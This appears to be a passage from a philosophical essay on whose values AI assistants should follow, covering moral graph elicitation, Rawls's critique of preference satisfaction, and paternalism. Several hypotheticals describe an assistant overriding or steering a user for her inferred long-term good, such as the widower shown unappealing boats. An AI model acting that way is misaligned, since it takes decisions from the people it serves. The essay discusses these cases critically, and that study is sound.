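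Economists and philosophers have proposed repairs, of which Harsanyi's informed preferences are one. Another is to ignore choices that people make under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction. Some theorists "launder" preferences by correcting them for known biases, or look at what people would prefer to prefer. Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair needs a judgement from outside the preferences. Suppose a man places a bet at three in the morning. Somebody has to decide whether tiredness disqualifies the bet, and whether drink or grief would. Somebody also has to decide what full information is. Does a woman who is about to enter a convent need to have read the historians who doubt the Gospels? People will probably answer according to what they think a good life requires, and her ranking of the options does not settle it. (The same paper argues that a developer needs a theory of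 value even to choose which comparisons to put to people.)

A liberal can accept much of this without giving up on preferences, because some outside judgements are far less controversial than others. Devout and secular users can agree that a drunken bet is poor evidence of what the man wants. They can do so without calling gambling a bad way to live, so discarding the bet is compatible with neutrality of justification. The convent case is harder because people would disagree along religious lines about which information matters. The argument shows that repaired preferences contain some of the repairer's judgement, but not that they contain as much as a theory of value does.

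The missing reasons also matter when groups disagree. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse. A preference model represents this in the same way as a disagreement about ice cream. But the first group may think that free speech helps people find the truth, and the second that some speech damages people's dignity and safety. People can argue about these positions and sometimes revise them. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that a preference model can represent the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it only as a shift in what people happened to want, not as progress.

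Edelman's team is more hopeful than Larmore that people who exchange reasons can reconcile at least some of their values. If Larmore is right that talking widens disagreement about the good life, recording people's reasons would mostly document that disagreement in more detail.

### Fixing the form and leaving the content open

Values written as text can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues think text is too permissive. Anyone can contribute any sentence, including a slogan, and whoever controls how a slogan is interpreted can steer the system. A phrase like "Family Values" might summarise a careful view about child welfare or merely signal which side someone is on.

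They propose instead to restrict the form a value can take. English grammar rules out some strings of words, but it lets a speaker praise the king or call for his execution. A programming language's type system can stop a program from adding a number to a name without dictating what the program is for. They likewise distinguish theories about what is good, such as utilitarianism, from theories about what kind of thing a value is. They take a position only on the latter, and on this basis they deny imposing any particular vision of flourishing.

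The paper describes four ways to fix the form, which a designer can combine:

- Restrict what a value can be about, or how people write it down. If values are criteria that are part of living well, then "acquiring wealth" is not one, because money is a means to something else. Another proposal of this kind defines well-being by people's capabilities.
- Require a connection to practice. A rule counts as a norm only if a community actually accepts or follows it, or if it came from a legitimate process. A value has to come from someone's grappling with moral situations, or people have to accept it as a justification for action.
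- Check that a value or norm does the work that values and norms do in human life. The philosopher David Velleman suggests that values are considerations that remain beneficial across many standpoints, as honesty tends to be, whereas a local preference does not. For norms, the test might be whether people could justify them to one another.
- Require an improvement on some other value. Charles Taylor's idea is that a new value can correct an error or omission in an old one. Ruth Chang's is that a more comprehensive value can settle a conflict between two others. Respect for the person one is talking to might explain when honesty should come before tact.

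The grammar analogy fits the first of these best. A grammar determines whether a sentence is well formed, but not whether it improves on another sentence or would benefit people in many situations. Using the last two methods therefore involves some judgement of content. The paper argues that the person who holds the value, or the moral community, should judge what counts as an improvement, and that the theory supplies only general considerations for doing so. How much the designers decide then depends on how they collect those judgements.

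### How a moral graph is made

Edelman and colleagues grant that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Their main worked example is moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed at the Meaning Alignment Institute. OpenAI paid for the work through a programme that chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI.

A participant first chooses one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One is the Christian girl's question about abortion. Another comes from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. The third is a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6th, 2021. The participant then says what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

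A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviews the participant to find out what she attends to in choices of that kind. If she offers a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing it is meant to protect. If she cannot say, the chatbot can ask for a story from her own life, or ask about someone she admires and what that person would notice. It is also supposed to check that the things she mentions matter to her in themselves, not just as a means to something else. According to the researchers, 97% of participants reached the next stage, including some who began with "Abortion is murder".

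That stage is the value card, which has a title, a one-sentence instruction and a short list of things to attend to. The card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, asks ChatGPT to spark genuine curiosity in the user and help her do the same for others. Its list includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, and chances to guide her towards her passions. The participant can ask for changes until she is satisfied. Software then merges cards that direct attention to the same things. In a later check, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

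A developer cannot tell from the cards alone which value to use when two conflict, so the researchers ask which is wiser. One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who make such a change. In the parenting case, someone who used to instil discipline realises that the point was to give the child a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a more powerful way to do that. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, with "not sure" as an option.

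If enough voters agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and label it with the context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

To pick the winning values, the researchers use PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links between them. Suppose ten people judge value B wiser than A, and five judge C wiser than B. On direct votes, B beats C by ten to five. PageRank also passes B's support on to C, so C comes out ahead. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which sets out the design, argues that if Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, it is reasonable to count Alice as partly endorsing Carla's, since Alice has said that Betty is wise about this. The designers can adjust how far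 along such a chain to go. Ideally, they write, the resulting model would be wiser than most users would expect or vote for themselves.

The abortion question gave some evidence that the method does this. A language model identified 60 conversations in which the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value among them was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of them. As more participants' judgements came in, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that the graph can find people with relevant experience without anyone appointing experts. The graph can also give a different answer from the one most people voted for, so someone who objects to the result cannot simply be told that she was outvoted.

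### What participants thought of it

The study recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% gained respect for the others.

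For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues also tested the method behind collective constitutional AI, in which people submit statements and vote on them, in two studies of 300 people each. Moral graph elicitation scored higher on every question about legitimacy. The researchers also had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was. People who opened with slogans were as likely as anyone else to say afterwards that their values expressed what they cared about.

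According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, Democrats and Republicans came up with slightly different values. But in many cases a Republican who had chosen one value and a Democrat who had chosen another both judged some third value wiser than their own. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. Republicans endorsed their values more strongly than Democrats did, were more likely to find the process clarifying, and trusted it more to produce a wise ChatGPT, though one might have expected them to be the first to feel that a chatbot was talking them out of their convictions. Democrats gained more respect for other participants than Republicans did.

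This counts against Larmore's pessimism, though less than it might seem. Participants voted only on pairs of values that a language model had picked out because one might plausibly be a wiser version of the other. GPT-4 then wrote a story for each pair in which the change made sense. The researchers say they crafted the stories to imply a gain in wisdom, and don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. It would help to show other participants an equally persuasive story in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline, and see how many approve of that change too.

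Another reason for caution is that everyone in the sample was American. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) also reports that some teams in the same grant programme found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that such optimists were more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. If the Prolific sample was similarly optimistic, it may have been easy to please. The participants were also judging only a process, because nobody had yet trained a model on the graph for them to use. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

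### The philosophy inside the form

Even if nearly everyone approves, the method might still favour some conceptions of the good, because its design includes several commitments made before anyone takes part.

The basic one is Taylor's idea of a value as part of living well and not a means to something else. This is fairly accommodating, since someone who wants to be rich can usually say what the money is for, and the interviewer will record that instead. But a man who sees building a fortune as an achievement in its own right, like climbing a mountain, might reasonably object that the paper treats his aim as only a means without asking him.

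Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, and the interviewer tries to get past such slogans to something more personal. For many people, though, a good life is inseparable from a certain kind of society. A socialist may care more about ending class divisions than about any criterion she uses in her own choices. The prompt used to rate participants' opening messages counted strong normative judgements about other people's lives, and attempts to persuade the reader, as signs of ideology, so most sermons would be rated highly ideological.

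The Meaning Alignment Institute gives "white supremacy" and "making the suckers pay" as examples of "bad values", and says that by its definition these are not values. The chatbot keeps asking questions until it finds a motive the participant can endorse and others can relate to, such as protecting one's community. Few liberals would object to keeping white supremacy out of a chatbot, and Patten's neutral state would not accommodate it either. But the designers seem to exclude it for its content rather than its form, since a committed racist could presumably list what he attends to and regard it as part of living well.

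The method also assumes a particular kind of moral progress. Following Taylor and Chang, it treats most conflicts between values as resolvable, either because the values belong to different contexts or because a more comprehensive value can include both. Klingefjord and colleagues say value conflicts are often illusory. Velleman's account, in which values are what remains beneficial from many standpoints, supports a similar view. Someone who thinks loyalty and justice can conflict in ways that no third value reconciles would not accept this picture. Neither would a traditionalist who thinks wisdom means keeping faith with what earlier generations handed down and distrusts anyone who claims to have outgrown it.

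The researchers report that participants judged it wiser to ignite a child's curiosity than to discipline him, and wiser to help someone think critically about several perspectives than to give her a list of them. These are attractive ideas, and 500 Americans chose them without being told to. They are also close to the ideal of individuality that Mill's critics find controversial. The published examples do not establish whether this resemblance comes from the participants, from GPT-4's stories or from the theory.

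The designers, the Meaning Alignment Institute, acknowledge some of this. They say that their process filters out group interests at several stages and should not be used to settle questions about who wins and who loses. They also warn that the process may favour introspective people, or work better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians, and that the chatbot may "lead the witness".

### A value of obedience

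One interview in the study, which Klingefjord and colleagues publish in full, is a good test of the grammar reply. Their language model rated this participant's first answer to the abortion question the most ideological. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder. When asked for a personal experience, she recalled thinking she was pregnant at college. She said she would have had an abortion then because she was more concerned about herself, but her faith had since matured and she now looked to the Bible for guidance.

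The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christian users. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own, because Jesus is the only way to God. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her, and that ChatGPT would respect other users' beliefs in the same way. She refused again. When the chatbot asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT, she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview.

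The card captured more of her view than one might expect, including loyalty to religious principles and the consequences of not adhering to them. But it left out her belief that her religion is true and the others are false. She wanted ChatGPT to support the true faith, whereas under the card it would support whatever faith the user has. A Muslim, a Christian and an atheist who believes in religious freedom could all endorse the card, which is presumably why the designers like it. The reassurance that persuaded her was also misleading, because the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to use the graph to train one model for everybody, not a separate model that would apply her card only to her.

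Her card then went into a branch of the graph about religion, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that value, ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. The researchers describe the change as a further reduction in ideology, but a believer who thinks that conscience should submit to God's command would describe it as a change to a different religion.

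Liberals may feel little sympathy for her, since she wanted ChatGPT, among other things, to treat other people's faiths as false. A developer can refuse that on the ground that other users are entitled to their own religion. But this is a liberal principle about how to treat people, and the idea of a grammar doesn't imply it, so the developer should defend it as a liberal principle.

The harder case is a nun who has taken a vow of obedience and wants nothing from anyone else. Suppose she tells the interviewer that she obeys her superior because she promised God that she would. The interviewer asks what good thing the rule protects. She might say humility, which would make a good card. Or she might say that it protects nothing, and that she would owe God obedience even if it did her no good. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that not every rule has a value underneath it, and says that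 in such cases the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. The card might then be accurate but omit the most important thing in her life.

A more flexible interviewer could avoid this. If the nun regards obedience as part of living well, the definition seems to allow a card that tells ChatGPT to attend to what her vow requires. But comparing values would still be a problem. Other participants would read a story about someone who moves from obeying a command to understanding the reasons behind it, and most modern Americans would probably say that the person had become wiser. The nun's value would stay on the graph, linked to another that is marked as wiser. So the graph fails the test of equal treatment, even though the card can accommodate her fairly well.

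If the developer simply recorded preferences, she could compare two answers and pick the one that explains what her vow requires, without being asked why. That is a real advantage of preferences over structured values, although it would not help her much if the developer pooled her choice with those of thousands of raters who have never taken a vow.

### Endorsement and authorisation

Defenders of the moral graph can reply that the participants do not see it this way, since nearly nine in ten felt well represented. For a liberal like Larmore, who asks whether people could accept the terms that bind them, that is better evidence than an argument about grammar. Defenders who make this reply are claiming that people accept the philosophy in the method, which is a different defence from claiming that the method has none.

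Much then depends on what participants endorsed, and the researchers describe the study's best-known figure for this, 89%, in more than one way. In their results section, Klingefjord and colleagues say that they showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and that 89% agreed their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix, citing that section, says that 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. These findings are quite different, because a participant can think their value was placed fairly and still prefer it to the winner. If participants only accepted the position as fair, the figure supports the legitimacy of the process, but it does not show that the religious participants came round to "Faith-anchored personal growth". The weaker reading is probably safer,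 since the results section describes what participants actually saw. *Full-Stack Alignment* also uses a version of it, reporting that 89% found the process and its output fair.

A high average also does little to show that the method is neutral. The 11% matter most here, especially if they share an outlook. Randomly scattered dissent would suggest ordinary dissatisfaction, but if most of the 11% held that morality consists in obeying God, the method would be failing one conception of the good in particular. A breakdown by party cannot reveal this, because many Republicans and Democrats are not religious, and many religious people do not think of their faith as obedience.

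Another reply relies on users' authorisation of the guidance rather than on values that everyone can endorse. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Its authors, who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that this could easily turn into paternalism, particularly if a system has hidden assumptions about the good and pushes users towards them. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help align her immediate actions with her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for her.

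Suppose a user learning Spanish tells her assistant not to translate anything until she has tried it herself. When it later withholds a translation she wants, it is following her instructions. If the company had instead made this behaviour compulsory because it decided that its users rely too much on translation, the assistant's replies might be identical, but the user would have good reason to resent them. Laukkonen and colleagues compare acceptable guidance to that of a doctor or lawyer, whose client benefits from expert judgement but makes the final decision. They add that people who simply want a system to follow instructions should be able to have one.

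This suggests a less contentious use for structured values. The nun could choose an assistant that understands her vow and helps her keep it, without anyone else having to rank obedience against autonomy. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar assistant. When a user mentions healthy living, it asks what she cares about, which might be joy in physical activity rather than her blood results. By contrast, a single moral graph for all users sets goals for people who had no part in making it. The Meaning Alignment Institute hoped for a wise model that would advance its users' long-term flourishing but not always obey them directly. Under the distinction in *Positive Alignment*, such a model is acceptable for users who have asked for it.

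But consent does not remove the need to choose values. Most people never change the settings on their software, so the company still has to decide how the assistant behaves for someone who has authorised nothing in particular. Laukkonen and colleagues say there is no "view from nowhere" in alignment. Every attempt has a cultural vantage point, and some people will find the result harmful. They propose to base AI on values that embrace liberty and pluralism, or at least do not rule them out, which is similar to the foundation of Patten's neutrality. They acknowledge that some cultures reject even these values.

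They also leave open when a system may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her "implied or longer-term flourishing". A goal the user has stated can count as an authorisation, but a goal the system has inferred raises the same problem as the case of Wright's patient, whose AI decides that she really wants the treatment. Even stated goals can conflict. Suppose a user told her assistant in January to keep her off social media, and in March she asks it to open the app. Both instructions are clear, but she may have changed her mind or may just be bored.

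## Liberal and perfectionist objections to satisfying preferences

The nun's case supports satisfying preferences only if doing so doesn't commit a developer to a theory of the good. In *Social unity and primary goods* (1982), the liberal philosopher John Rawls argues that satisfaction is itself such a theory, and that a society that measured everyone's life by it would be imposing that theory on people who reject it.

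### Satisfaction as the one rational good

Rawls divides theories of justice by whether they recognise one rational conception of the good or many. Plato, Aristotle and Aquinas recognised one, while liberals such as Locke and Kant thought that fully rational people could hold conflicting conceptions. Rawls puts utilitarians with Plato because they hold that satisfaction is the only thing good in itself. They seem liberal because they don't mind whether people find satisfaction in prayer or in football, but they value both only as ways of getting it. Rawls explains that utilitarians who want democracy make the good subjective because there would be no reason to expect a society organised around salvation or artistic excellence to be democratic.

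His argument turns on what it takes to say that one person is better off than another. He borrows a formula from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who discussed it without endorsing the view:

w = u(x, y)

x stands for a person's circumstances, including her possessions, rights and opportunities; y stands for the person herself, with her abilities, desires and final aims; and w is her overall well-being. For a society to use u as its public standard, everyone must rank all combinations of x and y the same way. Suppose a devout farmer scores 6 and an atheist in the city scores 8. The farmer must then agree that it would be better to be the atheist. Because her faith is part of y, she also has a reason to give it up if losing it would raise her score.

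Rawls calls the ranking behind u a "shared highest-order preference". He says people who lived by it would be "bare persons", ready to drop any conviction or loyalty if doing so promised more satisfaction overall. Rawls adapts the idea from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm and notes that Kolm credits it to Harsanyi, whose principle of preference autonomy was supposed to leave each person's good to her own judgement. Arrow was also uneasy about the formula and wrote that reducing someone to a list of qualities was "denying his individuality in a deep sense".

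Rawls thinks real people have no such shared ranking. He imagines a society in which one group values gentleness, contemplating nature and caring for natural things, while the other values self-discipline and the excitement of risk and rivalry. Each group judges the other's way of life by its own aims, and they have no common scale for comparing the two.

Rawls would therefore leave people's aims out of the comparison. He replaces y with a constant that is the same for every citizen and covers only the capacity to act justly and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Citizens then differ only in their shares of "primary goods", which are useful for almost any plan of life. These goods are basic liberties, free choice of occupation, access to positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. A person with expensive tastes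 gets no extra income for them, because Rawls holds adults responsible for adjusting their aims to what they can fairly expect.

He concludes that anyone who accepts utilitarianism has taken a side on what is good, but he does not claim to have shown that it is false. His argument also applies only to public comparisons between people in matters of justice. An assistant that helps a user plan a pilgrimage does not have to decide whether she is better off than an atheist. It would need some such comparison to trade off her satisfaction against his, and it may also need one for a single user if her aims could change.

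### Arneson's empty basket

The philosopher Richard Arneson used to defend a version of the view that Rawls attacks. In *Neutrality and Utility*, Arneson (1990) uses "preference" to mean a personal value judgement. Feelings and urges often accompany this judgement, but when they differ from it, the person's "sincere judgment of what is best for oneself" decides what she prefers. For Arneson, her welfare is the satisfaction of what Harsanyi would call her informed preferences, so far as they concern her own life. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, quotes a related paper from the same year in which Arneson compares the good on this account to "an empty basket" that each person fills according to her own considered evaluations.

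The basket suggests an answer to Rawls. If the farmer fills hers with faithful service to God, her life goes well to the extent that she serves God faithfully. She does not have to care about satisfaction, let alone trade her faith for more of it. She also need not share the view about satisfaction that a theorist uses to measure her welfare.

This protects the farmer from having to think like a bare person, but it doesn't make the measurement neutral. Suppose she achieves six-tenths of what she aims at and the atheist achieves eight-tenths. The theorist says the atheist is doing better, but the farmer thinks even a perfectly successful life without God would be worse than her own, and this may be among her most considered judgements.

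Voorhoeve shows that the difficulty arises within a single life, because people care about which preferences they have. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who would not want to stop caring about art. By Paul's present standards, the best life is that of a successful artist who loves art, with a value of 1, and the worst is that of a struggling artist who has come to want what bankers want, with a value of 0. Paul's actual life gets 0.8, because he would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. He gives the life of a successful banker with a banker's values only 0.3, but he would give it 1 if he became that banker.

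By his present standards, Paul should stay an artist, because that life scores 0.8 and banking scores 0.3. If each life is judged by the standards he would have while living it, banking scores higher, at 1 against 0.8. Voorhoeve finds both methods unsatisfactory. Judging by later standards neglects Paul's present interest in what sort of person he becomes, while judging by present ones disregards how he would see his own life after the change. Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced Paul or interfered with his thinking. But an AI career assistant that talked to him every day for years could help cause the change, and the aim of satisfying his preferences would not tell its developer whether to encourage it.

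The basket also permits more interference than one might expect. In a note on heroin, Arneson considers the argument that the state may ban a drug because addicts cannot hold down a job. He thinks this works only if nobody in a modern society would choose, on reflection, a life that ruled out steady employment. If a particular person would not choose such a life, someone with an entirely subjective theory of the good can accept that as a reason to restrict her liberty. He adds that a general ban raises hard questions of fairness to everyone else. By the same reasoning, an AI system with a confident estimate of a user's considered preferences would have a reason to override the ones she expressed.

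Arneson's defence resembles the one that Edelman and colleagues offer for structured values, since in both the theorist fixes a form and people supply the content. Arneson's form is that things are good for a person because she would, on reflection, prefer them. Perfectionists deny this, and so do many religious believers, who think they should want God because God is good, and that God would be good for them even if they never came to want him. A liberal who objects to structured values because their form contains a philosophy cannot reasonably excuse preference satisfaction on the ground that its philosophy is only in its form.

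### Neutrality for reasons that are not neutral

A liberal can admit all this and still defend neutrality. Patten distinguishes between neutrality as a master principle, which every other justification must satisfy, and neutrality as a "downstream" value, which follows from other values that need not be neutral themselves. People often have partisan reasons for staying neutral. In his example, the United States might keep out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. Similarly, the framers of a constitution might protect all speech regardless of content because they think free speech helps reveal the truth.

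The distinction matters because critics often attack neutrality by arguing that it rests on values that are not themselves neutral. In 1973, for example, Thomas Nagel argued that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point presupposes an individualistic ideal, on which the best anyone can wish for is to pursue her own path unimpeded. This sort of objection does not undermine Patten's view, because he admits that his own starting point, a fair opportunity for self-determination, is not neutral.

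In Patten's view, people contradict themselves when they demand equal treatment for a way of life that would deprive others of self-determination, since they appeal to an opportunity they would deny to others. He thinks his view is compatible with the state also having some reason to favour ways of life it considers valuable. He adds that policies that prevent people from fulfilling religious commitments are especially harmful, and need a compelling purpose that the state could not achieve in a less burdensome way.

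A defender of preferences can use this reply if she drops the claim that deference requires no philosophy. She can then say that developers should defer to users because self-determination matters. But those who favour structured values can argue in the same way. They can admit that they rely on a contestable idea of what a value is, and claim that this idea leads to even-handed treatment of users. Showing that the other side has philosophical commitments is then no longer enough, so the two sides have to compare how contestable their commitments are and how fairly the systems built on them treat people.

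### What makes a life go well, and who may decide

Liberals mean two different things when they say that preferences matter. One is a claim about welfare, which Harsanyi held, that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, perhaps after reflection. The other is a claim about authority, that some matters are hers to decide whether or not her life goes better as a result. The argument from respect relies on this second claim.

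Suppose a widower asks an AI assistant to help him sell his house and buy a boat, and the assistant correctly predicts that he would be more satisfied in a flat near his daughter. If his preferences matter because of his welfare, the assistant has a reason to steer him towards the flat, for instance by showing him unappealing boats. If they matter because he has authority over his own life, the assistant may tell him what it expects, but should then help him look for a good boat.

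Rawls's argument damages the claim about welfare, at least when people offer that claim as a way of avoiding theories of the good. They can still defend it as a better theory of the good than its rivals. The argument does not damage the claim about authority, because people can respect the widower's decision without ranking the boat against the flat. The claim about authority also fits Rawls's view that citizens take charge of their lives within the limits of justice and society does not evaluate their aims.

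But the principle that survives is narrower than "satisfy people's preferences". Rawls writes, "Desires and wants, however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice." A man who longs for a boat has no stronger claim to public money for one than a man who would mildly like one. Each has authority over his own money but not over his neighbour's.

Even if a system has correctly predicted that the widower will agree to sell his house, it still has to ask him, because a prediction is not a decision. Raters are not making decisions about their own lives either, so the argument from authority, like the one from knowledge, supports deferring to users much more than it supports training a model on the pooled choices of strangers. Developers would have to defend such training on other grounds, such as that it produces useful answers.

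The idea of authority is not neutral, since some traditions give a father authority over his adult daughter's marriage. Patten's answer can be applied here, with different results for the two religious cases. The nun exercises authority over her own life when she vows to obey her superior, so an assistant can help her keep the vow. The father claims authority over someone else's life, and a developer who refuses to help him enforce it is openly relying on the value of self-determination.

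### Principles people could agree to, and norms for a role

Much of what a chatbot does lies outside any one user's authority. The developer has to decide what the system should mention without being asked, how it should describe a religious dispute, and what it should do when a request affects someone who isn't in the conversation. One response to Rawls's argument is to base these decisions on principles that people with different conceptions of the good could accept.

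Gabriel's 2020 paper describes three ways to find principles for aligning AI. Developers could start from principles that many traditions already support for their own reasons, such as human rights. They could ask, as Rawls did, what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society or their own conception of the good. Or they could combine people's actual views by a fair voting procedure. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that it is not enough for a system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because these standards leave too much open when several parties are involved and do not give the people affected a justification they could accept. They would instead align AI with principles that come out of a fair process.

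Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with preferences. The people with a stake in that role would negotiate the norms. Different systems could then serve different ends, within norms that limit harm and work to everyone's benefit.

A remark by Rawls gives this proposal some support. He restricts primary goods to questions about a society's basic institutions, and observes that people properly compare one another on other grounds in other settings. We choose a birthday present by what a friend would like, a doctor looks at what a patient needs to get well, and a teacher may consider how hard a pupil has tried. None of these judgments requires deciding what makes a life good overall. Similarly, a tutoring system could decline to give a student the answers to a take-home exam because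 its role is to teach, and its developer would not need a theory of how much learning contributes to a good life.

Relying on the norms of a role works best when the role is narrow and has a settled purpose. A general-purpose assistant fills many roles, from tutor to something like a confessor, and people disagree about what a good confessor does. Even familiar roles can involve disputes about the good. Devout parents may want a teacher to pass on a tradition, while their secular neighbours want one who encourages children to question it. Negotiating the norms of teaching would then reopen the disagreement that relying on the role was supposed to avoid.

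In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov ask why someone who reasonably disagrees with an AI system's answer to a controversial moral question should accept it. One possible reason is that the method used to align the system tends to get moral questions right. Another is that the method has political legitimacy, as an election may give a losing voter reason to accept the winner. They conclude that crowdsourced moral judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI provide neither reason, and that reasonable moral disagreement remains an open problem for AI safety.

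They criticise existing methods, so their argument does not refute Gabriel and Keeling, who also want a better process. It does suggest how much that process would have to achieve. Even if nearly everyone agreed that a chatbot should respect the Christian girl's conscience when she asks about abortion, they could still disagree about whether it should describe the development of the foetus without being asked. Unless the agreement reaches that level of detail, someone has to interpret the principle, and that person gains the power the principle was meant to control. Rawls wanted enough convergence for people to go on cooperating willingly. This is easier to reach than complete agreement, though it offers less to the person who still thinks the answer was wrong.

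### Critics who give up neutrality

Perfectionists draw a different lesson from the fact that satisfying preferences is not neutral. If every approach depends on some view of what is good, they would rather look for the best view. Joseph Raz, whose *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is the best-known work of liberal perfectionism, thought that many incompatible lives are good and that people should shape their own lives. But he held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it for worthwhile ends, so governments have reason to provide good options and to discourage worthless ones, mostly without coercion. An assistant built on this view would help a user become a monk or a mountaineer, but would probably be less willing to help with a betting system.

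Perfectionists have their own reasons not to interfere with people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of the goods they value require people to direct themselves, and that nobody can force another person into a real friendship. But some perfectionists give greater achievements more weight than lesser ones, which can justify spending more on the people likely to achieve most. A developer who took that view might put its best work into helping gifted composers and see no injustice in neglecting rodeo fans.

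In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), George Sher addressed the worry that officials with a theory of the good will oppress people. Simon Clarke's *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager* (2012) reports Sher's argument that legal rights can protect people even when the state is not neutral about the good. The United States funds the arts and regulates public obscenity, partly to promote ideals of the good, and its citizens still have rights against the government. The equivalent for AI might be to guarantee users the right to a straight answer and the right to turn off any guidance, while leaving the developer free to promote good lives within those limits.

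Clarke replies that such rights may be a core of neutrality, with only a little room for perfectionist policies outside it. He also offers a wager, based on our not knowing the truth about God, sex or the importance of autonomy. If God requires a certain kind of worship, a perfectionist government might have good reason to force people to attend services, but a neutral government would not act on that reason. Clarke thinks we should give up the modest benefits of perfectionism to avoid the danger of such coercion.

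Whether Clarke's wager is a good bet depends on the stakes. If there is a 5% chance that the truth about the good would justify oppression, neutrality is the better choice only if the oppression would be more than 19 times as bad as losing the benefits of perfectionism in the other 95% of cases. That is plausible for a state that can imprison people, less plausible for a chatbot that users can ignore, and somewhere in between for a company with millions of dependent users. A consistent perfectionist could also ask why forced worship would be so terrible if God really required it and people were better off for it. The wager therefore appeals mainly to people who already object to coercion, whatever the truth about the good.

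Arneson eventually joined the critics. His 2003 essay *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy* is about whether governments should extend religious tolerance to all disputes about the good life. He writes in *Description of Research* that he had already rejected every form of the preference view in 1999. He now thinks some things are good for anyone to have, including enjoyment, achievement, knowledge, love and friendship, and he admits that how to choose and weigh the items on such a list is a big question.

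Arneson also rejects the argument from authority, at least as an absolute rule. He argues that strict anti-paternalism is unfair to bad choosers, because always deferring to people's choices suits those who are prudent and well informed but leaves the others to bear the results of their mistakes. He also disagrees with Quong's view that paternalism wrongs people by judging them incapable. If the evidence supports the judgement, he thinks acting on it is never in itself wrongfully disrespectful. This is a serious challenge to an AI company, which may have good evidence about which of its users manage money badly. But the company also collects and interprets that evidence, and it may profit from what it decides.

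In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2024), Alex John London and Hoda Heidari try to define good assistance without relying on either preference satisfaction or a ranking of lives. They draw on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be. On their account, an AI system gives someone meaningful benefit when it makes her better able to advance her life plan and her well-being while upholding her fundamental rights. Unjustified paternalism is one way of failing to do this, as are coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. By that standard, a system would be unjustifiably paternalistic if it promoted a benefit such as better health by taking over choices that belong to a person's life plan.

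The capability approach departs less from liberalism than Sher's or Arneson's view does. Rawls suggested that Sen's index of basic capabilities might be an essential complement to primary goods for people with special medical needs. A blind user and a sighted user may have the same chatbot subscription, but if the chatbot explains everything with diagrams, the blind user can't do much with it. A record of preferences may not reveal this, particularly if blind users have stopped using the product. But someone has to decide which capabilities matter, and the notion of a life plan isn't neutral either, since people who believe they should take each day as God sends it may not have one.

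### Where the burden of proof lies

A liberal who defends satisfying preferences on the grounds that people have authority over their own affairs has to show that the preferences a developer collects are decisions people have made about those affairs. A user's instructions and settings can count as such decisions if the user understood them, but comparisons by hired raters mostly cannot. A liberal who appeals to welfare has to defend the satisfaction of considered preferences as the right theory of a good life, and can no longer claim to do without such a theory.

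Those who prefer agreed principles or role norms must produce agreement on actual cases, including cases where people's religions conflict, and say who interprets the principles when people no longer agree. The relevant evidence would be whether people who lose an argument about a particular answer still consider the procedure fair.

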